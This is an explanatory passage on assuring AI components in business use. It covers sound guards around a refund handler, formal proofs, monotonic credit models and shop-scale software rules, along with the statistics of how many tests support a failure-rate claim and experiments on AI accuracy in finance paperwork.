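The £10,000 limit also covers only money going out. None of the five rules limits how many customers the handler wrongly turns away, which is the harm consumer law is mainly about. The simplest way to stop the handler from refusing customers by itself is to remove "decline" from its outputs, so that it can only approve a refund or refer the request to staff. The shop will then have to pay for more staff time.

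### The formal version

In October 2026 an engineer at Queen's University Belfast published a general account of this kind of guard. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, was writing about the design of aircraft parts, but the definitions fit a shop equally well. They separate three things that people easily confuse:

- The requirement, *R*, is what the firm actually wants, usually in ordinary language. For example, the shop wants to refund customers who are entitled to a refund.
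- The approved formalization, *Ŝ*, is a precise yes-or-no test that stands in for a stated part of the requirement. Someone with authority has approved it, and it has a version number. For the shop, this is the list of five rules.
- The verifier, *V*, is the program that applies the test. It is deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same answer for the same case.

The guarantee is that, for every valid input *i* and every AI output *o*,

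*V*(*i*, *o*) = accept ⇒ *Ŝ*(*i*, *o*) is true.

Tan calls this deterministic acceptance soundness relative to the approved formalization. Here *i* is the customer's request with the order record, and *o* is the proposed refund. The statement does not include the model's error rate, so the firm can treat the model as a black box.

Completeness is the reverse guarantee, that the verifier accepts everything that satisfies *Ŝ*. A guard does not need this guarantee, because blocking some good refunds wastes staff time and annoys customers but lets no forbidden refund through. A guard that blocked everything would be sound but useless, so Tan recommends reporting how often the verifier accepts. The firm also needs separate evidence about the fallback, because the person who takes over after a proposal is blocked may get it wrong.

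The framework also gives a way to work out whether the guarded system does better than the staff it replaces. Suppose that every refund decision is clearly right or wrong, and that staff handle the blocked cases as well as they would have done before. If the guard is sound, then

change in the share of correct outcomes = *P* × (*q* − *γ*).

*P* is the share of cases that the guard passes. *q* is the error rate staff would have had on those cases. *γ* is the share of passed cases that satisfy the rules but not the real requirement, such as the refund for the dropped kettle. With invented figures of 80 percent for *P*, 3 percent for *q* and 2 percent for *γ*, the system gets 0.8 percentage points more cases right than staff would have. If *γ* is 5 percent instead, it gets 1.6 points fewer right.

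A proof that the guard is sound gives no information about *γ*. The shop has to estimate *γ* by having people examine a sample of refunds. It also has to compare the machine with staff on the same kinds of cases. If the guard passes mainly easy cases, staff would have made few mistakes on them, so using their overall error rate would overstate how well the machine performs relative to staff.

Tan tried the framework on the design of a wing spar, the main beam inside an aircraft wing. An AI-written program for the spar's shape passed all 23 automatic checks at the first attempt. The stress calculations gave favourable results, but there was too little evidence that these were numerically reliable, so the process sent that part to an engineer instead of passing it. This was a single case run by the framework's author, so it shows that people can follow the procedure but doesn't establish whether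 it makes designs safer.

### Which components suit a guard

A guard is most useful when an AI component's answers are hard to produce but easy to check. Tan points out that if the check would repeat the whole job, the firm can keep the check and do without the AI. This limits the argument from design, because a simple guard often can't check the part of the job that needs a model.

Extracting fields from documents suits a guard well. Ordinary software struggles to find the total on a crumpled invoice but can check a proposed total fairly easily. Răduță, Velicu and colleagues (2026) describe such checks in *Zero Hallucination, by Construction*, a paper about a product from their company, FlowX.AI. The software looks for each extracted value in the source document, checks whether it is near a label such as "Total:", and confirms that the line items add up and that the invoice date comes before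 the due date. None of these checks uses a language model. If the checks fail, the system declines to answer or passes the document to a person.

The title is too strong, because a model could still extract a genuine total from the wrong invoice and pass all of these checks. The paper's figures for an insurer are illustrative, so they aren't evidence of how often the checks work.

Refunds are in between. A guard can easily check amounts and dates, but it can't check whether the customer dropped the kettle.

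An age estimator is about the hardest component to guard, because no simple program can check the age of a face. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish between guards that conventional engineering can assure and guards that themselves depend on AI. A drone that must stay inside a block of airspace can have the first kind, because an ordinary navigation system can determine its position. A self-driving car usually can't, because the guard would check the car's actions against a picture of the road that another AI system produced. In 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona detected a pedestrian more than five seconds before it hit her. A perfect rule against hitting pedestrians would not have helped, because the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and never correctly predicted her path. The same difficulty affects a lender's software for matching a selfie to a passport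 photograph.

A shop could add a second age estimator, trained on different data, and require both to agree that a buyer is old enough. If each one misses 5 percent of under-age buyers, together they miss 0.25 percent if their mistakes are independent, but still 5 percent if they make the same mistakes. Răduță and colleagues multiply the miss rates of their layers as if the mistakes were independent, an argument Bloomfield and Rushby call naive. Some cases are hard, and a tall 16-year-old with a beard may well fool both estimators. Agreement between language models should be treated with the same caution, because their mistakes can also be related. Tan cites work by Kim and colleagues, who found substantially correlated errors across more than 350 language models.

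Sometimes it is better to change the task so that a simple guard becomes possible. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest running an autonomous shuttle bus on a dedicated track, where it no longer has to recognise other traffic. A supermarket could similarly keep spirits off its self-checkouts with only a barcode check. The age estimator would make as many mistakes as before, but they could no longer result in a child buying spirits at a self-checkout.

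### Proofs about the surrounding code

Unlike a test, which tries only some inputs, a proof covers every input that meets its assumptions. An engineer can prove the refund guard's £10,000 limit in a few lines. At midnight the day's refund total and count are both zero. Each refund adds at most £50 to the total and exactly one to the count, so the total is never more than £50 times the count. The guard passes no more refunds once the count reaches 200, so the total never exceeds £10,000.

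An argument on paper can contain a mistake, and the real program may differ from the one the engineer had in mind. In formal verification, the engineer states the property in a precise language, and a small program called a proof checker checks each step of the proof that the code has that property. This process used to take experts years, so hardly any commercial software was formally verified.

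*Prediction* (Kleppmann, December 2025) forecasts that AI will make formal verification mainstream. A language model can write proofs even though it sometimes writes nonsense, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model tries again. This is another example of the guarded architecture, which suits proofs unusually well because they are very hard to find but easy for a machine to check.

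Less than a year later, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem had used the Claude models to prove security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026) reports that the proofs ran to 180 million lines. The project started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a library many unusual inputs to see whether it fails. It turned each test into a formal statement that no input would make the program fail, which Claude then had to prove. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) adds that the work exposed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed.

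The guarantees apply only to 239 particular entry points into the libraries and to inputs under 64 MB, within a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They also mostly concern crashes and memory errors, and a refund program might have neither and still pay £50 to everyone who asked. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a compression format, matches the format's published standard, OpenNET reported. That result is closer to what a shop needs, but it was possible because someone had already written an exact standard, and few shops have written one for refunds.

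A guard also depends on the software beneath it. Many firms write business rules in Python, and a proof about a Python program assumes that Python itself works as expected. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) used AI agents to copy the main Python interpreter, function by function, into the proof language Lean and to prove properties of the copies. By 9 November 2026, 4,071 functions had passed review, about 16 percent of the interpreter. The work produced 418 bug reports, of which about 55 described ways for ordinary Python code to crash the interpreter or corrupt memory. The proofs apply to the Lean copies, and the match between each copy and the original has been tested on tens of thousands of inputs but not proved.

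By late 2026, a firm with a few good engineers could probably have produced a machine-checked proof of a short refund guard, but it could not have proved everything beneath it, including the database, the operating system and the payment provider's software. A reviewer can't read 180 million lines of proof and doesn't need to, but someone has to read the statement the proof establishes and judge whether it is the right one.

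### Proofs that actions follow written rules

Engineers can also prove that a guard enforces a policy by using a solver such as Z3, a program that searches for values that satisfy a list of logical conditions. They write down the policy and the guard's logic, then use the solver to search for a refund that the guard would pass but the policy forbids. If one exists, the solver can produce it. If the solver shows that none exists, the guard conforms to the policy for every possible refund. Some solvers also output a certificate that a separate program can check.

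The same method finds rules that conflict. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that the "expert systems" of the 1980s ran on long lists of rules that were reasonable individually but could be inconsistent or incomplete together. For example, a shop might require every refund to go back to the original card, and also forbid payments to expired cards. Together, these rules leave a customer whose card has expired with no permitted refund. A solver can find this conflict before customers complain about it.

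This works only for rules about facts that the software holds. A solver cannot use an instruction to be generous to loyal customers until somebody defines "generous" and "loyal".

### Proofs about the model itself

Engineers can also prove some useful properties of a small model. For example, a lender might want to promise that an applicant's credit score never falls when their income rises and everything else stays the same. Mathematicians call this relationship monotonic.

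Many scoring models add up points from hundreds of small decision trees. Each tree uses a few tests to sort the applicant into a "leaf", which carries a set number of points. Without a constraint, training can produce odd dips in the score. If a handful of borrowers earning between £30,000 and £32,000 happened to default, a tree may assign that band fewer points than the band below it.

Common tree-building software, such as XGBoost and LightGBM, can build a model in which a higher income never lowers an applicant's score. In the basic method, the lender marks income as a feature that may only raise the score. During training, the program compares the points on each side of every income division it considers, and discards the division if the higher earners would get fewer. Otherwise it sets a boundary halfway between the two values. For example, if a division at £30,000 would give 40 points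 to people below it and 50 to people above, the boundary is 45. As the tree grows, every leaf on the lower side must be worth at most 45 points and every leaf on the upper side at least 45, whatever other questions lead there. Someone whose income rises past £30,000 therefore can't lose points in that tree. If a higher income never lowers the points from any single tree, it can't lower the total.

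A validator can check the finished model without trusting the software that built it. The score changes with income only at the thresholds in the trees, so there is a finite number of cases to check. For each tree, the validator's program compares every pair of leaves that two applicants could reach if they differed only in income. The tree passes if the higher earner's leaf never gives fewer points. If every tree passes, the model is monotonic in income. The model can still be monotonic when a tree fails, because other trees may offset the drop in points. In that case, a solver can search the whole model for a pair of applicants who differ only in income and where the higher earner gets a lower score. It will either find such a pair or prove that none exists, though the search may take too long on a large model.

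The constraint on income applies only when everything else stays the same, but a pay rise also changes the ratio of the loan to income. If the model uses both, the lender must also require that the score never rises as that ratio rises. Because the constraint compares only stated incomes, an applicant who leaves the income box blank could score higher than one who truthfully enters a low figure.

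A monotonic model can also be a poor predictor. A model that gave every applicant a score of 500 would satisfy the constraint. The constraint helps a US lender with its refusal letters, because an applicant who is told that their income was too low can't lose points by earning more. But the lender still has to show that income was among the main reasons for the refusal.

Much less can be proved about larger neural networks. Researchers have worked on methods to guarantee that tiny changes to an image won't change a network's answer, but according to Bloomfield and Rushby, these methods worked only for relatively simple systems as of 2024. They also point out that people really want the answer to be right, which such a guarantee does not ensure. Nobody can write a formula for what a 16-year-old looks like, so the firm can't prove that an age estimator is accurate and has to test it on people.

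### Separate software in a shop scale

Regulators have handled a similar problem with shop scales, some of which now use a camera to recognise fruit and vegetables. *AI-Based Object Recognition*, by the scale maker Bizerba, describes a shopper putting produce on the scale, choosing from a short list that the software displays and taking the label. European law requires the weighing to be correct, but it would be tedious to recertify the whole scale every time its maker taught it to recognise a new variety of apple.

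WELMEC, the association of European authorities for legal measurement, offers a solution in its software guide, Guide 7.2 (2023). The maker may put all the "legally relevant" software, such as the code that calculates and displays the weight, in a clearly separate part. All other software must communicate with this part through a protective interface that is as small as possible and fully controlled by the legally relevant part. The maker can then change the other software without another conformity assessment. The design is optional, and WELMEC's guides are advisory.

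The current edition instead requires makers to protect the scale's software, settings and measurements against a list of possible attacks, including interference from software that is not legally relevant (WELMEC, 2026). Makers can still choose a design that separates the software.

It is less clear which side of the interface the recognition software belongs on. WELMEC's companion Guide 7.1 (2026) treats software as not legally relevant only if it cannot influence compliance with the law's essential requirements. Šťastný (2026), in *Designing trust in digital retail weighing systems*, argues that software that selects or confirms the product should count as legally relevant where that choice sets the price. This seems right, since charging the organic price for a kilo of ordinary tomatoes is overcharging even if the weight is correct. The shopper's choice from the list partly guards against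 mistakes, at least those that would cost the shopper money.

Šťastný, who works at the Czech Metrology Institute, also describes a case in which a boundary of this kind failed. In 2026 inspectors at a large retail chain put a 5 kg test weight on a scale connected to a till. The scale showed the correct weight, but when the cashier selected an item, the till showed ten times the true weight and price and processed the sale. The reported cause was a new model of barcode scanner with different firmware. The original evaluation had excluded the scanner because it counted as legally non-relevant. The system had passed its checks in 2024, including a complete test purchase.

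No AI was involved, but a recognition camera could cause the same problem. Somebody has to show that a part labelled irrelevant can't affect the result. A guard in the till that rejected any weight above the scale's capacity would probably have blocked a 50 kg sale, but not 300 g of grapes that registered as 3 kg. Šťastný considers it unrealistic for inspectors to reassess every shop after every change. The article suggests validating the full system in one pilot store, controlling the configuration of the others so that they stay equivalent, and running a few test purchases in each.

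### Where the argument is weakest

A guard enforces whatever rules it has, including wrong ones. If a shop extends its return window over Christmas and nobody updates the guard, no proof of soundness will reveal the error, because the program still matches its specification. Tan stresses that approving a specification does not prove that it captures the requirement. A firm can reduce the risk by tracing each rule to a sentence in its policy and having a second person derive the rules independently.

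If the firm tells reviewers to check only what the guard doesn't cover, anything missing from both the guard's rules and the reviewers' instructions goes unchecked. In the refund example, the five rules don't check whether the kettle came back to the warehouse, but a reviewer reading customers' messages may assume they do.

Some harms can't be captured by a rule about a single action. A guard on payments doesn't limit what the handler writes to customers, so the handler could misstate their legal rights or talk them into a voucher when they are owed money. Discrimination is even harder to prevent this way because it may show up only across thousands of decisions. Every approved refund could satisfy all five rules while customers with foreign names wait for staff twice as often as everyone else. The firm needs statistics to measure that difference.

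The guard's data can also be wrong. A check may run as designed and still pass a bad action if it receives bad values, which is why Tan's guarantee applies only to valid inputs. A fraudster who has taken over a customer's account will have real orders to claim against. The firm can also create the problem by letting the AI component write to the records that the guard reads. If the language model can mark an item as "returned" and the guard relies on that record, the model can in effect approve its own proposals.

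Finally, a guard can be so strict that staff work around it. Suppose 600 customers ask for refunds one day in early January. After the first 200 refunds, the guard sends the remaining 400 requests to staff, who may raise the daily limit and forget to lower it again, or approve the waiting cases in batches without reading them. People also learn to click past warnings, as a trader at a London bank did before making a very expensive mistake in 2022. The guard still works as specified, but its £10,000 limit never applied to refunds that staff approve.

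Nuclear plants reduce this pressure by using gentler controls before the crude one. Bloomfield and Rushby describe an ordinary control system, then a "limitation" system that keeps the plant within a safe range, and finally an emergency shutdown, which is disruptive and expensive and should therefore be rare. A shop could likewise send suspicious refunds to staff throughout the day and set the hard stop high enough that it seldom takes effect. It should also make temporary increases in the limit expire automatically and track how many blocked refunds staff later approve. If they approve 98 percent, either the rules are too tight or nobody is reading the cases, and the shop will have to re-examine a sample to find out which.

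## What a number of tests can establish

The number of people a shop needs to test an age estimator on depends on how low a failure rate the shop wants to claim. The arithmetic is short, and it also works for refund decisions or invoice totals, provided that somebody can tell which answers were right.

### A clean run

A component that fails a fraction *p* of the time passes any one test with probability 1 − *p*. If the tests are independent, so that one result doesn't change the odds of the next, it passes *n* tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A component that fails 1 time in 10 has a 35 percent chance of passing 10 tests in a row, but only a 4 percent chance of passing 30.

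The tester doesn't know *p*, but can work out how bad the component could be and still have a 5 percent chance of a clean run. That means solving

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a component passes n tests without a failure, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 clean tests, the limit is about 1 percent. Supporting a claim of at most 1 failure in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean tests.

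The limit comes with 95 percent confidence, which people often misread. As Salako and Zhao (2022) explain in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, this usually means that a component worse than the limit would have had at most a 5 percent chance of passing every test. It doesn't mean that this component has a 95 percent chance of being better than the limit. To calculate that chance, the tester also needs an estimate, independent of the test results, of how good the component was likely to be.

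Only tests relevant to the claim count towards *n*. If the claim is about under-age buyers, 30,000 approvals of adults don't show how often a store's estimator approves a 16-year-old. The same arithmetic limits what a chain can learn from a few dozen test purchases.

### Allowing for some failures

Requiring zero failures can reject good components. A component that fails 1 time in 1,000 has a tenth of the failure rate that a 1 percent claim allows, but it still has a 26 percent chance of failing at least once in 300 tests. A company can avoid this problem by planning a larger test that allows a few failures. The test must be large enough that a component with a 1 percent failure rate would have only a 5 percent chance of staying within the allowed number.

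| Failures allowed | Tests needed to support 1 percent | Tests needed to support 1 in 10,000 | Chance that a component failing 1 time in 1,000 passes the 1 percent test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 30,000 | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 47,400 | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 63,000 | 97% |
| 3 | 773 | 77,500 | 99% |

The shop has to choose a row before it starts testing. Suppose it plans 299 tests, sees one failure and then continues to 473. A component with a 1 percent failure rate now has two opportunities to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5 percent to about 7.5 percent.

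### Every group needs its own sample

An average error rate can hide a higher rate in one group. If a shop tests 300 under-age volunteers, 60 at each age from 13 to 17, and the estimator approves none of them, the upper limit on its rate of wrong approvals is 1 percent for that mix of ages. For 17-year-olds alone, the limit is about 5 percent, because only 60 of the tests were on 17-year-olds. The estimator is also most likely to get this age group wrong.

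A firm needs about 1,500 volunteers in total to support the 1 percent claim at each of the five ages, and 3,000 to do so separately for boys and girls. Random sampling requires even more people when a group is small. If a group makes up 5 percent of the population, the firm has to test 6,000 people to find 300 members of that group, so it's usually cheaper to recruit from each group directly.

Even then, the shop has shown only that the estimator's failure rate is below the limit for every group. Two groups could pass while the estimator fails nine times as often on one as on the other. A lender worried about discrimination has to measure that difference, which usually takes more data than checking each group against the limit.

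### Tasks with several steps

The more steps a task has, the more likely it is to go wrong. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, calculates the chance of at least one failure in *n* inputs as 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the probability of failure on each input. The same formula works for steps if their errors are independent and any error spoils the result. With a 1 percent error rate at each step, a five-step refund goes wrong about 5 percent of the time and a 20-step task about 18 percent.

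For a ten-step task to fail no more than 1 percent of the time, each step can fail only about 1 time in 1,000. Showing this takes 3,000 tests of each step without a failure, or 30,000 in all. But 300 runs of the whole task without a failure support the same 1 percent claim directly, with no assumption about how the errors combine. Tests of single steps are still useful for finding out what went wrong.

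### Very reliable software

The classic papers on this subject reach more pessimistic conclusions because they concern aircraft and nuclear plants. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, considered a requirement of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. They showed that if the only thing known about a program is that it has run for a certain time without failing, there is only an even chance that it will run that long again without failing. An even chance of a billion failure-free hours would therefore require a billion failure-free hours of testing, or more than 100,000 years. Butler and Finelli calculated that with 10,000 copies of a similarly demanding system on test, the expected wait for a single failure would be 114 years.

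Fixing faults as they appear doesn't remove this limit. The faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less. In one system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, the average time between failures grew by a factor of about 3.6 while total testing time grew by a factor of nearly 12. A repair can also add a new fault, and the only way they saw to rule that out by testing was another long run without failures.

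Adding a second check doesn't reduce the number of tests needed, because the two checks may make the same mistakes. Showing that a pair of checks together miss only 1 case in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests of the pair, the same as for a single component. Butler and Finelli made this argument about programs written by separate teams. They cited an experiment in which researchers ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than they would have expected if the versions failed independently.

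Most commercial components don't need this kind of reliability. A shop can run enough tests to support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 100, or even 1 in 10,000. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) point out that the confidence people need varies by orders of magnitude between everyday and critical systems. They also warn that small risks can become intolerable when a system repeats them at vast scale, so a large retailer may need a stricter target than a small one.

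These results are a good reason to distrust very low failure rates in a sales brochure. UK nuclear industry guidance cited by Littlewood and Strigini did not allow anyone to assume a failure rate below one in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software. A supplier that promises one wrong approval in a million is claiming a rate a hundred times lower.

Butler and Finelli found one exception, for systems that receive inputs infrequently in use but can process them quickly in testing. If a system handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing could be enough even for their strictest target. They thought this helped little with flight control, which handles ten or more inputs a second. A refund handler is much closer to the exception, since a shop can replay a year of requests overnight.

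Determining the right answers is the expensive part of testing. At two minutes a case, checking 30,000 refunds takes a person 1,000 hours. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, acknowledged that cheap computing had made much longer tests feasible, but said this made it more important to ask whether the testing software and the answer key were trustworthy. If 1 percent of the answers in the key are wrong, no number of tests against it will establish a failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

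### Evidence from before the tests

Assessors usually know something besides the test record, such as who wrote the software, how they reviewed it and whether anyone has proved part of it correct. Bayesian statistics can take this into account by having assessors state their beliefs before testing, as a prior, and then update them with the results. But nobody can honestly assign a probability to every possible failure rate. In conservative Bayesian inference, assessors state only the beliefs they can defend and assume the worst about everything else.

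Suppose that a review and a machine-checked proof have made the assessors 95 percent sure that the shop's refund guard has no faults. They have no view on how often it would fail if it had a fault. The guard then handles 10,000 realistic proposals without a mistake, and the shop wants to know how likely it is to handle the next 10,000 without a mistake.

The assessors look for the failure rate that makes the forecast worst. A fault that caused 1 failure in 100 proposals would almost certainly have shown up already. A fault that caused 1 in 10 million would probably stay hidden through the next batch too. The worst case is about 1 in 14,000, from a formula in Salako and Muhammad (2025), *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. A guard with that failure rate has a 49 percent chance of handling the first 10,000 proposals correctly and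 a 24 percent chance of handling all 20,000. Dividing the chance of two clean batches by the chance of one gives

(0.95 + 0.05 × 0.24) / (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.49) ≈ 0.987.

So the next 10,000 have at least a 98.7 percent chance of being clean, compared with about 50 percent for assessors who start with no information. The same method gives at least 96 percent for the next 100,000. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a similar effect, in which *n* clean hours make another 10*n* likely if prior confidence is 95 percent.

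Most of this confidence comes from the prior. If the assessors were only 50 percent sure that the guard had no faults, the same clean run would guarantee only 83 percent confidence for the next 10,000. So they need good evidence for their 95 percent prior. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if a development method has succeeded in all *n* of its past uses, and nobody knows anything else about it, its chance of succeeding next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). By that formula, a team would need to have already built 18 faultless guards to justify 95 percent, and the nineteenth would have to be much like the others.

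This method is harder to use on the AI component itself. Nobody thinks that an age estimator or a language model is free of faults, and Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that such components may be ineligible because the prior depends on understanding how the system works. A lender could state a weaker belief, perhaps that the failure rate is probably under 1 percent because the last version's was, but it would have to defend that belief for a model that nobody fully understands.

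Bloomfield and Rushby also describe how a firm can spread the testing over time. It launches on a small scale, with enough evidence for the first year, and uses that year's record to support wider use in the second. This works for aircraft because people notice when one crashes. A teenager who gets beer from a self-checkout won't report the error, so a year without reported errors in a shop counts as evidence only if staff have been checking a sample of the decisions.

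### Is it harder to audit an accurate model?

Wang (2026) argues in *The Verification Tax* that better models are harder to audit. The paper is about calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. When a well-calibrated model reports 90 percent confidence, it is right 90 percent of the time. Calibration matters when other software acts on the confidence score. For example, a lender may set interest rates from a predicted probability of default, and an invoice-reading system may send only its low-confidence answers to staff.

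The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. An auditor estimates it from *m* cases with known answers. Wang's main theorem is that, in the worst case, no method can reliably get the estimate much closer to the truth than about

(*Lε*/*m*)^(1/3),

where *ε* is the model's error rate and *L* measures how sharply the gap can change between one confidence level and the next. The result leaves out a constant and a small logarithmic factor. Because of the cube root, halving the uncertainty takes eight times as many cases.

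Suppose the auditor has 10,000 cases and *L* is 1. The uncertainty is about 2.2 percentage points for a model that is wrong 10 percent of the time, and 1 point for a model that is wrong 1 percent of the time. The better model has the smaller uncertainty, but that uncertainty is as large as its error rate. For a model that is wrong 1 time in 1,000, the auditor would need a million cases to bring the uncertainty down to the error rate. Better models are therefore "harder to audit" only relative to their error rates, though that is often the comparison that matters.

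Wang also finds a threshold at roughly 1/*ε* cases, below which no method can detect a calibration error as large as the error rate. This makes sense, since an auditor with fewer cases expects to see less than one mistake.

Wang also proves that nobody can measure calibration without correct answers. Two models can give the same outputs with the same confidence and differ only in how many of those outputs are true. Having a second language model grade the first doesn't solve this unless someone has checked the grader against known answers. A shop should ask for that check when a supplier's accuracy report relies on an AI grader.

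An auditor who chooses which confidence levels to examine can reduce the uncertainty to about √(*ε*/*m*). Testing the model that is wrong 1 percent of the time then takes roughly 100 cases instead of 10,000. The auditor must find enough cases at each chosen level, which may be difficult for a small lender.

Wang's largest figures deserve some caution. In an illustration based on the EU's AI Act, Wang calculates that auditing a model across ten demographic groups would take 1.25 million labelled cases. Wang gets this total by adding ten separate requirements of 125,000, but a single random sample of 125,000 should contain enough people from every group, because Wang assumes that even the smallest group makes up 5 percent of the population.

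The theorem's assumptions fit some commercial components better than others. One assumption is that many of the model's confidence scores lie close to its overall accuracy. That may be true of an invoice reader that is nearly always correct and has high confidence scores, but a credit model's predictions spread over a wide range. Another is that the gap between confidence and accuracy changes smoothly with confidence. If the gap has a simple known shape, such as the same overconfidence throughout, the auditor needs far fewer cases. But Wang concludes that no number of cases is enough to audit the calibration of a chain that includes a database lookup, because the lookup's output can change abruptly.

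A shop can still count wrong refunds. The rule of three requires no assumption about smoothness, and a component that only answers yes or no at a fixed threshold may not need calibrated scores. On one large set of exam questions, Wang found that calibration was nearly five times harder to verify than accuracy. Designers can make the safety case easier to support by basing it on the error rate rather than calibration where possible.

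### When the numbers stop being valid

Every limit in this section assumes that the tests resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini stress that reliability is a property of a product in a particular environment, and that nobody knows how to convert a result from one environment to another. A narrow scope helps most with this problem. If a refund handler receives only a customer's message and an order record, the shop can describe its inputs and draw tests from last year's requests. The shop can also send unusual requests to staff, which keeps live cases closer to the tested ones. An open-ended assistant has no comparable set of inputs to sample from.

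The tests may also be less independent than they look. Three hundred photographs of 30 teenagers are closer to 30 tests than to 300, and 30 tests without a failure support an upper limit of only about 10 percent on the failure rate. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), Salako and Zhao use a model in which one failure makes another more likely. Suppose a component fails 1 test in 100 overall, but after each failure has a 50 percent chance of failing the next test. In their model, it would have a 22 percent chance of passing 300 tests, compared with 5 percent if the tests were independent. According to the paper, if the prior evidence is weak, further passes can lower a cautious assessor's confidence. An unreliable component whose failures come in rare clusters would also be expected to produce a long run of passes.

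Narrowing a component's scope doesn't make its test cases independent and may make them more dependent, since an invoice reader that misreads one supplier's layout will misread every invoice from that supplier. But a firm with a narrow component can usually identify what the cases have in common and count each supplier, rather than each invoice, as one test.

Drift limits how long any test result stays valid. Wang's rule is to divide the error the firm can tolerate by the rate of drift, so if the firm can tolerate 2 percentage points and calibration worsens by 1 point a month, the result is valid for two months. A component with only a few inputs gives the firm less to monitor for drift, but fraudsters will adapt to a narrow refund handler as readily as to a broad one.

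Developers can also spoil a test by using it repeatedly. Suppose they try 20 versions of a prompt on the same 300 cases, and every version has a true failure rate of 1 percent. If the versions make unrelated mistakes, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one gets a perfect score. The usual precaution is to keep back a set of cases and use it once, on the final version. A narrow scope makes fresh cases easier to collect, but it doesn't prevent developers from looking at the reserved cases early.

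Finally, a supplier may replace the model without telling anyone. The old tests apply only to the old model, so the count of clean tests returns to zero unless the firm can show that the new model is no worse. A contract that fixes the model version protects against this better than a narrow scope does. But a narrow component is quick to retest, because the firm can run several hundred saved cases overnight and already has the right answers. The firm should also record the model version with every decision, so that it can tell which decisions the old tests covered.

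## Experiments on accuracy, consistency and human checking

Researchers measure how well AI does commercial work by giving models realistic tasks with known answers. Formulas for test counts show how much a firm can conclude from a result. The better experiments run every task several times, because an AI that handles one customer's refund correctly may get an identical request wrong an hour later.

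### Six document tasks from finance

Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, tested AI on six kinds of paperwork that are common in regulated finance.

| Task | What the model had to do | Accuracy | Agreement between repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field extraction | Copy 12 facts from a fund's offering document | 100% | 99.3% |
| Screening | Check the parties to an investment against a list of 36 names | 98.3% | 100% |
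| Reconciliation | Check whether a closing balance follows from the opening balance and 15 to 24 transactions, and give any discrepancy | 79.9% | 90.6% |
| Categorisation | Classify a client under EU investment rules and give the criterion | 88.9% | 96.9% |
| Summary | Summarise a fund's filing and attribute each claim to a passage | 96.4% | Not measured |
| Comparison | Compare fees and withdrawal terms across four filings | 88.1% | 53.3% |

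For the last two tasks, Ahuja checked only whether the cited passages and figures appear in the filings, so a misleading summary could still score well.

Ahuja tested four models, two closed and two with openly available weights, on six tasks, and set each model up in three ways. The plain set-up only told the model to do the task. The second also told it to cite a passage for each answer, state its confidence, and decline when the document didn't support an answer. The third added another pass, in which the model reread its output against the source and corrected it. Ahuja ran each of the 72 configurations of task, model and set-up three times and scored 5,093 answers.

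To pass the demonstration standard, a configuration had to get everything right once, on one document, which is roughly what a manager sees at a sales pitch. Of the 72 configurations, 57 passed. Only 32 met the production standard, which has four criteria:

1. Accuracy: at least 99 percent of answers are correct across all documents and repeats.
2. Reproducibility: the same input gives the same output every time.
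3. Groundedness: at least 95 percent of the passages that the tool cites really occur in the source.
4. Detectability: the tool is more confident when it is right. Ahuja takes a random correct answer and a random wrong one, and requires at least a 70 percent chance that the correct one has the higher confidence. A useless confidence score would manage 50 percent.

Of the 25 configurations that passed the demonstration but not the production standard, 22 fell short on accuracy, 15 on detectability, 8 on reproducibility and 6 on groundedness. The other three were accurate enough and failed only because their answers changed from one run to the next. A manager watching a single run could check its citations but couldn't see whether the answers would change.

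Reconciliation is harder than field extraction, but for most of the models the gap is smaller than the difference in averages. Three of the models scored 98.6, 97.2 and 91.7 percent on reconciliation, and the fourth scored 31.9 percent, which lowered the average from about 96 percent to 80. The fourth model was about as accurate as chance at judging whether a balance reconciled, and it gave the correct discrepancy much less often. In a demonstration that asked only the yes-or-no question, it would have had an even chance of appearing competent. It also scored 92.7 percent across all six tasks, so a buyer who saw only the overall score would not have known about this weakness.

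The experiment collected too few answers to establish that a typical configuration reaches 99 percent accuracy, even if it passed the production standard. Each configuration produced only about 71 answers on average, including repeats of the same documents. Even if all 71 were independent and correct, the true error rate could still be as high as about 4 percent.

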